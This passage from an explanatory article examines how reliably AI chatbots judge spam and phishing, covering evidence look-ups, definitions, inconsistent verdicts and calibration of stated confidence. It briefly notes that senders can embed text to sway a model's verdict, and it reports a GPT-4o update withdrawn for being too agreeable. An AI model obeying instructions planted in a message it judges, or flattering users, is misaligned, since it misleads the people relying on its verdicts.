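Of the eight models tested this way, five improved and three got worse. Llama 3 8B improved the most, from 48% to 54%. Mixtral fell from 51% to 50%, GPT-4o from 62% to 53%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 57% to 36%. The researchers did not report this test for o1.

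The share of scams that GPT-4 Turbo caught fell from 83% to 10%, while it cleared far more of the clean messages. It probably took the lack of a bad report as a sign of safety. But many scams contain no link, and scammers can host forms and documents on popular websites, which the researchers' filter treated as safe. A model needs information about what a look-up can't rule out as well as what it found.

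These models are old, and newer ones may handle both the uncertain label and the link reports better, but even a newer model can't recover a sender's address that isn't in the prompt.

### Looking up the link and the sender

Wang and colleagues gained much more from link data with SmishX, a system built on GPT-4o that gathers evidence about a text message before judging it. The software follows a shortened link to its final address and checks when the domain was registered, since phishing sites are often new. It reads the web page and takes a screenshot. It also searches for the official domain of the brand named in the message. GPT-4o then judges the message using this evidence and the text.

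The researchers tested SmishX on 1,200 messages, of which 622 were legitimate, 259 were phishing and 319 were other spam. It was right about 98.2% of the legitimate messages. When they removed the look-ups and gave GPT-4o only the text, it was right about 92.6% of them, and about 71.4% of the 70 that contained a link. GPT-4o still caught every phishing message, as it had with the look-ups, so in this test the look-ups mainly helped it recognise legitimate messages.

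The messages in this test were easy to sort by links alone, though. Of the 578 phishing and spam messages, 566 contained a link, compared with 70 of the 622 legitimate ones. A rule that flagged every message with a link would have been right 93% of the time. The 71.4% figure is therefore more useful to someone who has received a real notice from a bank or courier, although it is based on only 70 messages.

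A genuine link doesn't prove that a message is genuine, because scammers can combine polished wording, a known brand and a link to the brand's real website with their own phone number. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) extended the SmishX detector to check phone numbers and email addresses against the brand's real contact details. With both versions running on DeepSeek V3.1, the original caught 91.3% of the 287 phishing messages and the extended version caught all of them.

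That gain amounts to 25 messages. Of the 287 phishing messages, the researchers had relabelled 18 as phishing themselves and added 10 because the dataset contained few messages with phone numbers or email addresses. On GPT-4o, the original SmishX had caught all of the other 259, so these 28 may account for most of the improvement. But link checks can miss this type of scam, and a newer model did not solve the problem. With GPT-5.4, the original system caught only 92.6% of the phishing.

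Look-ups also rely on evidence that is harder to manipulate than the message itself, because a sender can include text in it to influence the model's verdict.

### Add-ons that consult threat databases

Ordinary chatbot users can now run some of these checks. In February 2026 the security company Malwarebytes (2026) launched an add-on for ChatGPT that compares links, domains and phone numbers with its database of known threats. It can also look up a domain's registration details and warn when a phone number comes from an unexpected region. Users have to connect it in ChatGPT's settings, but they don't need a Malwarebytes account or a paid ChatGPT plan. They can then paste a message or attach a screenshot and ask, "Malwarebytes, is this a scam?"

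The version of the Malwarebytes add-on for Anthropic's chatbot Claude has separate tools for checking links, phone numbers, email addresses and domain registrations. On its *Malwarebytes* page, Anthropic warns that it does not control such tools and cannot verify that they will work as intended. Malwarebytes promises "verified assessment" of risky messages in its announcement but gives no error rates, so readers cannot use it to compare ChatGPT's verdicts with and without the add-on.

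A match in a threat database is strong evidence of spam, because someone has already connected that link or number with fraud. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that a message is safe, because a scammer may have registered the domain that morning or may be using a hacked website with a clean record. Checking the registration date helps with new domains but not with hacked sites. And no database shows whether the recipient has ordered anything, which would settle whether many delivery notices are spam.

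The add-on also needs something to look up, and a user who describes the message instead of pasting it may leave out any link or number. Digital Trends' *People are asking AI for help to fight scams now* advises people to remove phone numbers and other personal information before they share a message. Removing the user's own number makes sense, but removing the sender's number would take away one of the few things a tool can check.

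Checking a link can also be risky. Adnan and colleagues note that a phishing link may contain a code unique to the recipient. If a tool opens the full link, the visit can appear in the scammer's records and may lead to more targeted messages. Looking up only the domain avoids this.

### When the definition decides

People can disagree about whether a message is spam even when they know everything about the sender and the link, because they mean different things by spam. For example, a real shoe shop might send an email announcing 30% off boots until Sunday, with a link to its own site. A customer who signed up for offers would call it legitimate, but someone who never signed up, or who has tried twice to unsubscribe, would call it spam.

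Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with a narrower definition. They counted bulk messages as spam if they promoted potentially harmful products or services, such as gambling, digital currency or sex services, and treated bulk messages from legitimate businesses as legitimate. Under that definition, the shoe shop's email is legitimate whoever receives it. Their instructions to GPT-4o described both kinds of message. When the researchers removed the description of spam and tested the same messages, GPT-4o flagged only 64.6% of the spam, down from 99.1%.

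Adnan and colleagues later disagreed with some of the labels in that dataset. One message labelled legitimate advertised a driving job, with a shortened link and an option to reply STOP, and they considered it closer to spam. Their own system was very good at catching phishing, but it often cleared spam from well-known brands because the links and contact details were genuine. It had correctly identified the senders, but that doesn't show whether the recipients wanted the messages.

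Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B to sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid, first from the subject and body alone and then also from the sender, links and attachment names. With the extra data, the number of valid emails Gemini mistook for phishing fell from 398 to 215, and the number of phishing emails it mistook for valid fell from 33 to 13. But the share of spam it recognised also fell, from 28.7% to 24.7%, and it labelled most of the spam it missed as valid.

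The way the extra data was constructed partly caused this result. Most of the emails were synthetic variants, and the researchers allowed phishing variants to use only invented or look-alike domains, while spam and valid emails could use real ones. A real domain therefore suggested that an email was not phishing, but did little to show whether it was spam or valid. Still, Gemini had recognised less than a third of the spam even without that data. The researchers attribute this to the small difference between spam and valid email, and note that modern inboxes put much commercial email under headings such as "Promotions" instead of labelling it spam.

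Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, measured how much a model's labels depend on the definition it is given. They gave Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 competing published definitions of six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. The models labelled each text as fitting the definition, not fitting it, or indeterminate. The researchers counted how many labels changed when they replaced one definition with another and when they only reworded the same definition.

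Changing the definition altered between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels on average, depending on the concept and the model, while rewording altered between 1.4% and 22.2%. For every concept and model, changing the definition altered 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as rewording did. In one case, about a dozen people had protested outside a high school. All three models counted this as a protest when the definition required three participants, but not when it required 50.

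The 61.0% overstates the effect on individual texts. It comes from Claude Sonnet 5's labels for fake news. The model gave nearly every text the same label under each definition, so when that label switched, almost all of the texts changed. The next highest figure was 53.7%, for Gemma on assassination, where rewording changed 11.7%. The researchers also deliberately included borderline texts for protest and assassination, which makes large changes more likely.

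Spam was not one of the six concepts, so we can't assume these percentages apply to it. A fake bank login page would count as spam under almost any definition, so changing the definition should rarely change the verdict. Whether marketing email counts as spam depends much more on the definition, as with the borderline protests.

The definition also determines which facts a model needs. The share of protest texts that the models called indeterminate ranged from 8.6% to 63.2%, partly because some definitions required details, such as crowd size, that news reports often leave out. Defining spam as "unsolicited bulk email" creates the same problem, because the text of the shoe shop's email doesn't show how many people received it or whether this reader signed up. A line at the bottom saying "You are receiving this because you subscribed" doesn't help much, since a spammer can write it too.

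If a user asks a chatbot "Is this spam?" without defining spam, the chatbot applies whatever meaning it learned in training. Two chatbots could therefore understand the shoe shop's email correctly and still give opposite answers. If the user adds "I never signed up for this", the chatbot has the most important information under the "unsolicited" definition, but it can't check whether the claim is true.

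## Will it give the same answer twice?

Someone who pastes the same email into ChatGPT twice, with the same question, may get two different verdicts. *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?* (Bartell, 2026) tested this on ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, three chatbots that anyone can use. The test set was 2,000 emails written by people, some legitimate and some suspicious. Each chatbot had to classify every email and score how suspicious it was, in six separate runs with the same prompts.

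ChatGPT processed every email, but in the abstract Bartell calls its scores and categories "highly inconsistent". The inconsistent categories are a problem for a user, though the inconsistent scores may not matter much. Copilot was reliable and accurate on the emails it processed, but it processed fewer and may have skipped some of the hard ones. Gemini returned some incomplete or malformed answers.

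Newer models seem more consistent in a test of security and privacy advice. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) compares ten answers from each model to each of 270 questions. A question counted as consistently answered if the ten answers were more likely than not to support one another. GPT 5.5 met this standard on 97.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. The standard is lenient. For example, two runs of Gemini 3.1 agreed on the default file permissions for a Linux computer, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data. A model's one-word verdict can also change even when its advice stays much the same.

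Repeating a prompt shows whether the answer changes but not why. The software may have picked different words at random, or the provider's computers may have rounded numbers differently. Over a longer period, the user may have worded the question differently, or the developer may have changed the model.

### Random draws

Because a chatbot's software usually draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to different verdicts. If "spam" has probability *p* and "legitimate" has the rest, the chance that two runs give different verdicts is

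2*p*(1 − *p*)

If ChatGPT has an 88% chance of answering "spam", two runs on the same message disagree 21% of the time. Six runs all agree about 46% of the time (0.88⁶ + 0.12⁶), so they would give both verdicts on more than half of such messages. If lowering the temperature raises the chance of "spam" to 98%, two runs disagree about 4% of the time.

This calculation assumes a one-word answer. A chatbot that writes a paragraph before its verdict samples a hundred or more extra tokens, and each one affects those that follow. If one run describes a link as "unusual" and another describes it as "standard", the rest of the two answers may differ even more.

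The same temperature affects some models far more than others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had seven open models label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Each model labelled each text ten times at a temperature of 1, answering yes-or-no questions such as whether the text was about taxes. Three doctoral students labelled the same texts.

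OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once in ten runs on 11% of the texts the students agreed on and 41% of those they disagreed on. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.9% and 2.0%. Gemma evidently gives one label nearly all the probability even when people are divided. A changing verdict from GPT-OSS is therefore a useful sign that a text is borderline, but a steady verdict from Gemma is only weak evidence that people would agree.

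Developers who use a model through a programming interface can often set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. The ordinary ChatGPT app has no such setting. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures how much this reduces inconsistency when a model acts as a judge in an evaluation. For GPT-4o mini, the rate at which verdicts flipped between repeated trials fell from 13.3% at a temperature of 1 to 2.8% at zero. For GPT-4.1 mini, it fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one of the 29 questions it was still 50%. The flips that remain at zero must have a cause other than random token choice.

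### Rounding on a busy server

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for every token.

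A provider's computers process many users' requests together in batches. The order in which the software adds numbers depends partly on the size of the batch, which depends on how many people are using the service. In a 2025 article, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason that models give varying answers even at a temperature of zero. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the article on his blog and found its argument convincing. The same email can therefore get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times.

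Providers can prevent this, but doing so slows the system. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, software for running language models, that keeps the calculation the same whatever the batch size. It slows the system by about 34% on average. An earlier version of the method, from Thinking Machines Lab, slowed it by 61.5%.

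Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured how much such settings matter when a program sorts text into categories. They tested 180 small classifiers, not chatbots, which they had trained on tasks such as judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. They changed one setting at a time and kept the classifier and the text the same. When they changed nothing, the scores were identical to the last digit.

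At full numerical precision, changing only the batch size altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved the probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. In bf16, a number format that stores fewer digits, one text's probabilities shifted by 56.7 percentage points. A shift that large always changes the verdict when there are two labels, but not necessarily when there are more. Most of the label changes occurred where the two leading labels had almost the same probability.

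Kasa and colleagues prove a rule that explains this pattern. The label can't change if the gap between the probabilities of the two leading labels is more than twice the amount of probability that moves between labels. Suppose a filter gives "spam" 97% and "legitimate" 3%, a gap of 94 points. The probability of "spam" could drop by 30 points, to 67%, and the verdict would still be "spam". If the split were 52% to 48%, a drop of 3 points would reverse it. Someone who checks only the labels would miss the first change, even though it is ten times as large as the second.

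The rule covers any change in the probabilities, but one setting in the study changed them enough to flip labels even when the probabilities were not close. To process texts of different lengths together, software adds blank filler to the shorter ones. In the classifiers built on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the filler came before the text and changed the position number of every word, so the model received a different input. The label changed in about a fifth of the comparisons for these classifiers. No labels changed in the same test with Qwen3, a newer model that handles positions differently, so filler is probably not a major cause of changing verdicts in current chatbots.

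Rounding may affect a chatbot's verdict more than it affected the classifiers' labels. A classifier computes its label in one step, while a chatbot picks a long series of tokens, and if rounding tips a near tie at any of them, the rest of the answer can change. Still, repeated runs at a temperature of zero mostly agree. Toth and colleagues had five models read 99 emails five times each and identify what the sender wanted the reader to do, such as follow a link or open an attachment, rather than whether the email was spam. Consistency was 98% for GPT-5.2, 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94% for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

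### How much agreement is luck?

Percentage agreement is the share of messages that get the same label in two runs. It can look high even when the runs have little in common. Suppose a chatbot judges 100 messages twice, with these invented results:

| | Second run: spam | Second run: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **First run: spam** | 83 | 7 |
| **First run: legitimate** | 7 | 3 |

The two runs agree on 86 of the 100 messages. But each run labels 90 messages spam, so they would agree on about 82 even if the chatbot assigned labels at random in that proportion. Both runs would label a message spam 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and legitimate 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Of the ten messages that the first run labeled legitimate, the second run labeled only three legitimate.

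A measure called kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Kappa is 1 when the runs agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Here it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. If each run had labelled half the messages spam, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% would give a kappa of 0.72. Researchers conventionally call values above 0.8 almost perfect agreement.

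Such gaps also occur in real data. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports agreement on several facts about published transport studies. Agreement on whether a data repository was available was 91.6%, but kappa was only 0.36. Agreement on whether the computer code was public was 96.8%, with a kappa of 0.83.

However, a low kappa doesn't always mean that a model is unreliable. When nearly all the labels are the same, changing a few of them can change kappa a lot. Nakamura and colleagues make the same point about a related measure, which could shift dramatically if one label among 100 texts changed. A study of repeatability should therefore report both figures, along with the share of messages that got each label.

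### The same question in different words

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compares rewording a prompt with rerunning it unchanged. A language model sorted astronomy research questions into categories at a temperature of zero. When the researchers reran the same prompt, kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.90 and 0.95. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, kappa fell to about 0.7. When they replaced the label names with neutral codes such as "L1" but kept the definitions word for word, kappa fell to about 0.56, and the model never used the code for questions that had been posed but not answered.

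The model was therefore relying partly on the labels' names, not just their definitions. "Spam", "scam", "junk" and "suspicious" have different connotations, so a user who switches between them may get different verdicts even with the same definition in the prompt.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) compared 20 prompts with the same meaning, also at a temperature of zero. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a number, a person or a place. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did best with a prompt that began by telling it to examine the meaning of the question, and worst with one that began "If someone asks the following question". The exact wording mattered more than the tone, as GPT-4o mini's average accuracy differed by only 4 points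 between the ten formal prompts and the ten conversational ones.

Liu then had the models rate political statements on a six-step scale from true to blatantly false. Accuracy barely changed with the prompt's wording, and Liu concludes that knowledge acquired in training keeps a model's answers stable. The evidence for this is mixed, because the main measure gave partial credit for a rating close to the right one, which hides small changes. Pairs of prompts produced identical ratings for only 46% to 71% of the statements.

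Both of Liu's tasks had six possible labels, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between spam and legitimate, and both models date from 2024. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested newer models on a two-way choice. The models read records of what AI agents had done and judged whether the actions were safe under a written policy. The researchers reworded the policy, for instance by moving its exceptions to the front, and three people checked that the meaning stayed the same.

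Weng and colleagues also ran each original prompt three times at a temperature of zero and subtracted the changes that occurred without any rewording. Otherwise, some changes caused by rounding would have seemed to come from the wording. On four small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. On the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, it changed no more verdicts than repetition did. Neutral rewording should therefore matter much less with a strong recent model than it did in Liu's test, although nobody seems to have run the same experiment on spam.

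#### Which instructions help

Nakamura and colleagues switched six prompt components on or off in every combination, which gave 2⁶ = 64 prompts, and ran them on their seven open models. Because the prompts differed in content, the study measures the effect of adding instructions more than the effect of wording. The table shows how much each component raised a model's agreement with the students' labels.

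| Component of the prompt | Gain in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules for classifying | 3.1 |
| Standard wording for the labels | 1.6 |
| A role for the model to play | 1.3 |
| A definition of the topic | about 0.6 |
| An instruction to reason step by step | about 0.6 |
| Background on the study and its data | 0.3 |

The gains are small, and they are in agreement with people, not agreement between runs. Still, the ranking suggests that stating a rule, such as how to treat marketing email (which also settles part of the definition of spam), helps more than telling the chatbot to act as a security expert.

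Changing the prompt also changed the label most often on texts the students disagreed about. In the studies where the students' labels were more reliable, GPT-OSS-20B gave different labels under two randomly chosen prompts for about 4% of the texts the students agreed on and about 17% of the rest. Five of the other six models showed the same pattern, and the exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest model.

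*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) reports a test of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models detected phishing significantly better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was, and they raised no more false alarms. This suggests that someone worried about phishing should ask about it directly. It doesn't show that rewording a question without changing its meaning would change the answer, because the two questions had different meanings.

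### When the model itself changes

A developer can change a model without changing the name that users see. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too agreeable. Someone who asked about the same email on 24 and 26 April could have used two different versions of "GPT-4o". It is not known whether the update affected verdicts on spam.

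The answer can also change if the provider keeps the same model but runs it differently. When Kasa and colleagues moved their classifiers from a graphics processor at full precision to an ordinary processor at lower precision, 0.3% of labels changed for classifiers built on BERT. For one type built on GPT-2, 5.6% changed on average, and 39% in the worst case. These are small research models, and a commercial provider would presumably test such a move first. But accuracy tests can miss these changes, because overall accuracy stays the same if as many verdicts change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

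Developers who use the programming interface can often reduce the risk of an unnoticed update by requesting a dated version of a model, but app users generally can't. Weng and colleagues recommend that researchers report both the exact version and the date of a test. Without these details, even a recent result for "ChatGPT" may describe a model that users can no longer access.

### Voting over several runs

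A common remedy is to run the same prompt several times and take the most frequent verdict, as Topcuoglu and colleagues did with five runs in their test of scam messages. (Someone who asks for a confidence score can average the scores instead.) If the runs are independent, the effect depends on how often a single run is right:

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of three runs | Majority of five runs |
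|---|---|---|
| 88% | 96% | 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 12% | 4% | 1% |

Voting makes the model's more likely verdict win more often, which helps when that verdict is right and does harm when it is wrong. In the bottom row, a user has about one chance in eight of getting the right verdict by asking once, but only about one in 70 by taking the majority of five runs. Five runs can also cost five times as much. At a temperature of zero, they mostly repeat the same answer, so voting makes little difference.

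To get independent verdicts in the app, a user has to start a new conversation each time, because otherwise the previous verdict is part of the prompt. If the verdicts differ, the message may be borderline for that model. If they all agree, the user knows only that the model is consistent.

Taking a majority vote across differently worded prompts reduces the variation caused by wording as well as by random sampling. In Liu's question-sorting test with GPT-4o mini, average agreement was about 71% between two single prompts, nearly 90% between the majority verdicts of groups of five prompts, and 95% with groups of ten. The last figure is probably too high. Liu had only 20 prompts, so two groups of ten chosen at random would share five prompts on average and would agree partly for that reason. Liu warns that voting can reinforce a wrong answer when a model has a systematic bias, and calls the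 result "stubborn consistency".

Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, found that models can be much more consistent than they are accurate. They had six models sort 428 software problem reports into three categories, using three prompts and running each combination three times at a low temperature. All three runs agreed on 81.5% to 97.2% of the reports, depending on the model and prompt, and kappa was always above 0.8. But after voting, the best combination was right on only 81.5% of the reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the basic prompt was right on 70.6%.

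Rewriting an email can also change whether a model calls it spam. Toth and colleagues used 3,300 original emails and six rewritten versions of each, which kept the email's purpose but changed its length and the organisations it named. Given only the subject and body, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled all seven versions correctly for 61% of the emails and all seven incorrectly for 14%. For the remaining quarter, the verdict depended on the version. A majority vote could correct some of that quarter but none of the 14%, most of which were spam emails that Gemini called valid every time.

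A consistent "mistake" can also expose an error in the answer key. Gemini never labelled one email from an old phishing collection as phishing, in any version. Toth and colleagues checked it and found a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

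## Does its stated confidence mean anything?

In July 2026, a reader sent ConsumerAffairs an email, supposedly from Microsoft 365, that threatened to deactivate the reader's email address and had a "Verify Here" button. Staff copied the text into ChatGPT, which called the email "very likely a phishing scam (98–99% confidence)". It cited the vague wording, a footer from a construction company in Florida, and a link that led through a Google address to an unrelated website.

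The verdict was almost certainly right, but a single verdict can't show whether the stated confidence was accurate. It is accurate only if 98 or 99 of every hundred verdicts that ChatGPT gives with "98–99% confidence" are right.

Checking whether verdicts given at 98% confidence are right 98% of the time takes a lot of verdicts. If a tester collects 100 of them and finds two mistakes, that fits the claim, but a chatbot that is right only 95% of the time would make two or fewer mistakes in about 12% of such batches. The mix of messages matters too. If these phishing verdicts are right 98% of the time when half the messages are phishing, they would be right only about 84% of the time when one message in ten is, because there would be fewer phishing messages to catch and more legitimate ones to flag by mistake.

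### Calibration in ten bands

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. For example, if a chatbot gave each of 1,000 messages a probability of being spam, testers could measure its calibration by grouping messages with similar probabilities and comparing the average probability in each group with the share that turned out to be spam.

| Stated probability of spam | Messages | Average stated | Actually spam | Gap in percentage points |
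|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 300 | 4% | 8% | 4 |
| 10–20% | 60 | 15% | 20% | 5 |
| 20–30% | 30 | 25% | 30% | 5 |
| 30–40% | 10 | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| 40–50% | 10 | 45% | 50% | 5 |
| 50–60% | 10 | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| 60–70% | 20 | 65% | 55% | 10 |
| 70–80% | 60 | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| 80–90% | 100 | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 96% | 86% | 10 |

This chatbot is overconfident at both ends. Messages in the top band are spam less often than it states, and messages in the bottom band are spam twice as often. The usual summary is the average gap, weighted by the number of messages in each band:

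calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |stated ᵦ − actual ᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of messages in band *b* and *N* is the total. Here it comes to 8.4 percentage points, and the top band accounts for 4 of them because it holds so many messages.

A score can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If half of all messages are spam and a chatbot answers "50%" every time, its calibration error is zero, but its score doesn't help separate spam from other messages. Researchers therefore also measure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

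### Three measures of certainty

Stated confidence is the number the model writes. Label probability is the probability it assigns to the token for its verdict, such as the 88% for "spam" in the earlier example. Agreement is the share of repeated answers that give the same verdict. If four out of five runs return "spam", agreement is 80%.

If the model answers in one word at a temperature of 1, agreement over many runs approaches the label probability, because every run is a draw from the same probabilities. The two can differ widely if the model reasons first. Once it has written "so this must be spam", the label "spam" is almost certain to follow, even if another run would have concluded "legitimate". Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which compares label probability with stated confidence in GPT-4o and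 two Llama models. The label probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence and were usually slightly less well calibrated.

Stated confidence reflects some information beyond the label probability, though that information may or may not be accurate. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines a model's internal activity just after it writes an answer and before it writes its confidence. That activity explained up to 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what six measures of token probability explained.

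Users of the ChatGPT app can get only stated confidence and agreement. Even developers can't always see label probabilities. In Michael and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o provided probabilities for its five most likely tokens, and OpenAI's o3 provided none.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared all three measures on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model sorted film reviews, Amazon products and Yahoo questions into categories.

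| Measure | Calibration error, in percentage points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 23.5 | 66% |
| Label probability | 28.3 | 62% |
| Agreement among four answers | 29.6 | 57% |

Stated confidence did best of the three, but none did well. Random numbers had a slightly lower calibration error (22.3 points), although their AUROC was no better than chance.

### What the early studies found

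Before ChatGPT existed, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published an encouraging result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability of each letter. In the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were right. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and the model chose that option too rarely. An "uncertain" label for suspicious messages might cause similar problems.

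Those models had only learned to predict text. A version trained further on human feedback, as chatbots are, was badly overconfident. Raising the temperature to 2.5 when converting its scores into probabilities largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two possible labels, that adjustment lowers a probability of 98% to 83%.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports the same effect in newer models. It argues that training a model to earn rewards makes its label probabilities overconfident, while training it on correct examples makes them well calibrated. Training on examples cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points.

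In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied the confidence that chatbots state in their answers. Most of the stated figures were between 80% and 100% and were multiples of five, which the researchers suggest may imitate the way people talk about confidence. Average calibration error fell from 52 points for GPT-3 to 18 for GPT-4, but GPT-4's AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was only 63%, where 50% is chance. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% for every answer. Its calibration error was therefore just 6.4 points, but a user could not tell from the stated confidence which answers were wrong.

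Agreement worked better in that study. On the same kind of mathematics problem, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 rose from 55% with stated confidence to 93% with agreement among five answers. On professional law questions, it rose only from 52% to 66%. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so mistaken runs tend to give different ones. When there are only two labels, mistaken runs all give the same wrong one, which may be partly why agreement did so poorly in Merdjanovska and colleagues' test.

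### Newer models are better, but unevenly

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Results differed greatly between tasks, as the table shows for three of the models. Each cell gives the average stated confidence, then the share of answers that were right.

| Questions | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
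|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false general knowledge | 93%, 85% | 83%, 86% | 99%, 85% |
| Logic puzzles from a law school test | 86%, 36% | 82%, 97% | 98%, 97% |
| Reading comprehension | 79%, 93% | 76%, 98% | 93%, 99% |

GPT-4o stated more confidence on the logic puzzles, where it was usually wrong, than on the reading questions, where it was nearly always right. Across all the models, confidence changed less than accuracy as questions got harder, so the models, like people, were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If this pattern holds for spam, a chatbot's stated confidence is most likely to be too high on the messages hardest to judge.

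*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test (0.105), and GPT-5 at its standard setting scored 0.117. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, at 0.367.

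A stated confidence of 98% seems to be common for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, its stated confidence was at least 90% on all 123 answers and averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were right. The grading program sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, such as how a date was written, so the real gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably smaller than 15 points.

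Stated confidence can far exceed accuracy on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry. It put its chance of resolving them at 61.7% on average but resolved 10.3%. Its estimates were not reliable as probabilities, but they were useful for comparing problems because it usually gave higher chances to the conjectures it resolved.

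*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes the same pattern in a task closer to spam detection, telling real images from synthetic ones. Calibration error was 54 points for GPT-5.1, 32 for Gemini 3 Flash and 20 for people, and the models hardly ever chose "unsure". When the researchers combined each verdict and its confidence into a single "looks synthetic" score, the models separated real from synthetic images better than their stated confidence had suggested.

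The most direct recent evidence on phishing is the study by Malik and colleagues, in which the models saw only facts about each email and not its text. Jev 1.13 had the lowest calibration error, at about 16 points, and the three language models had errors of up to about 22 points. The language models' prompt used "CONFIDENCE: 0.95" to show the answer format, which may have nudged them towards high figures. Nobody seems to have published a calibration test of ChatGPT's stated confidence on messages that users paste in.

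Asking ChatGPT the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree is not a safe substitute for asking how confident it is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the tests, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement tests. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were about as accurate. The questions were very hard, so the error rate for ordinary spam should be much lower.

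### Eleven scores for thousands of emails

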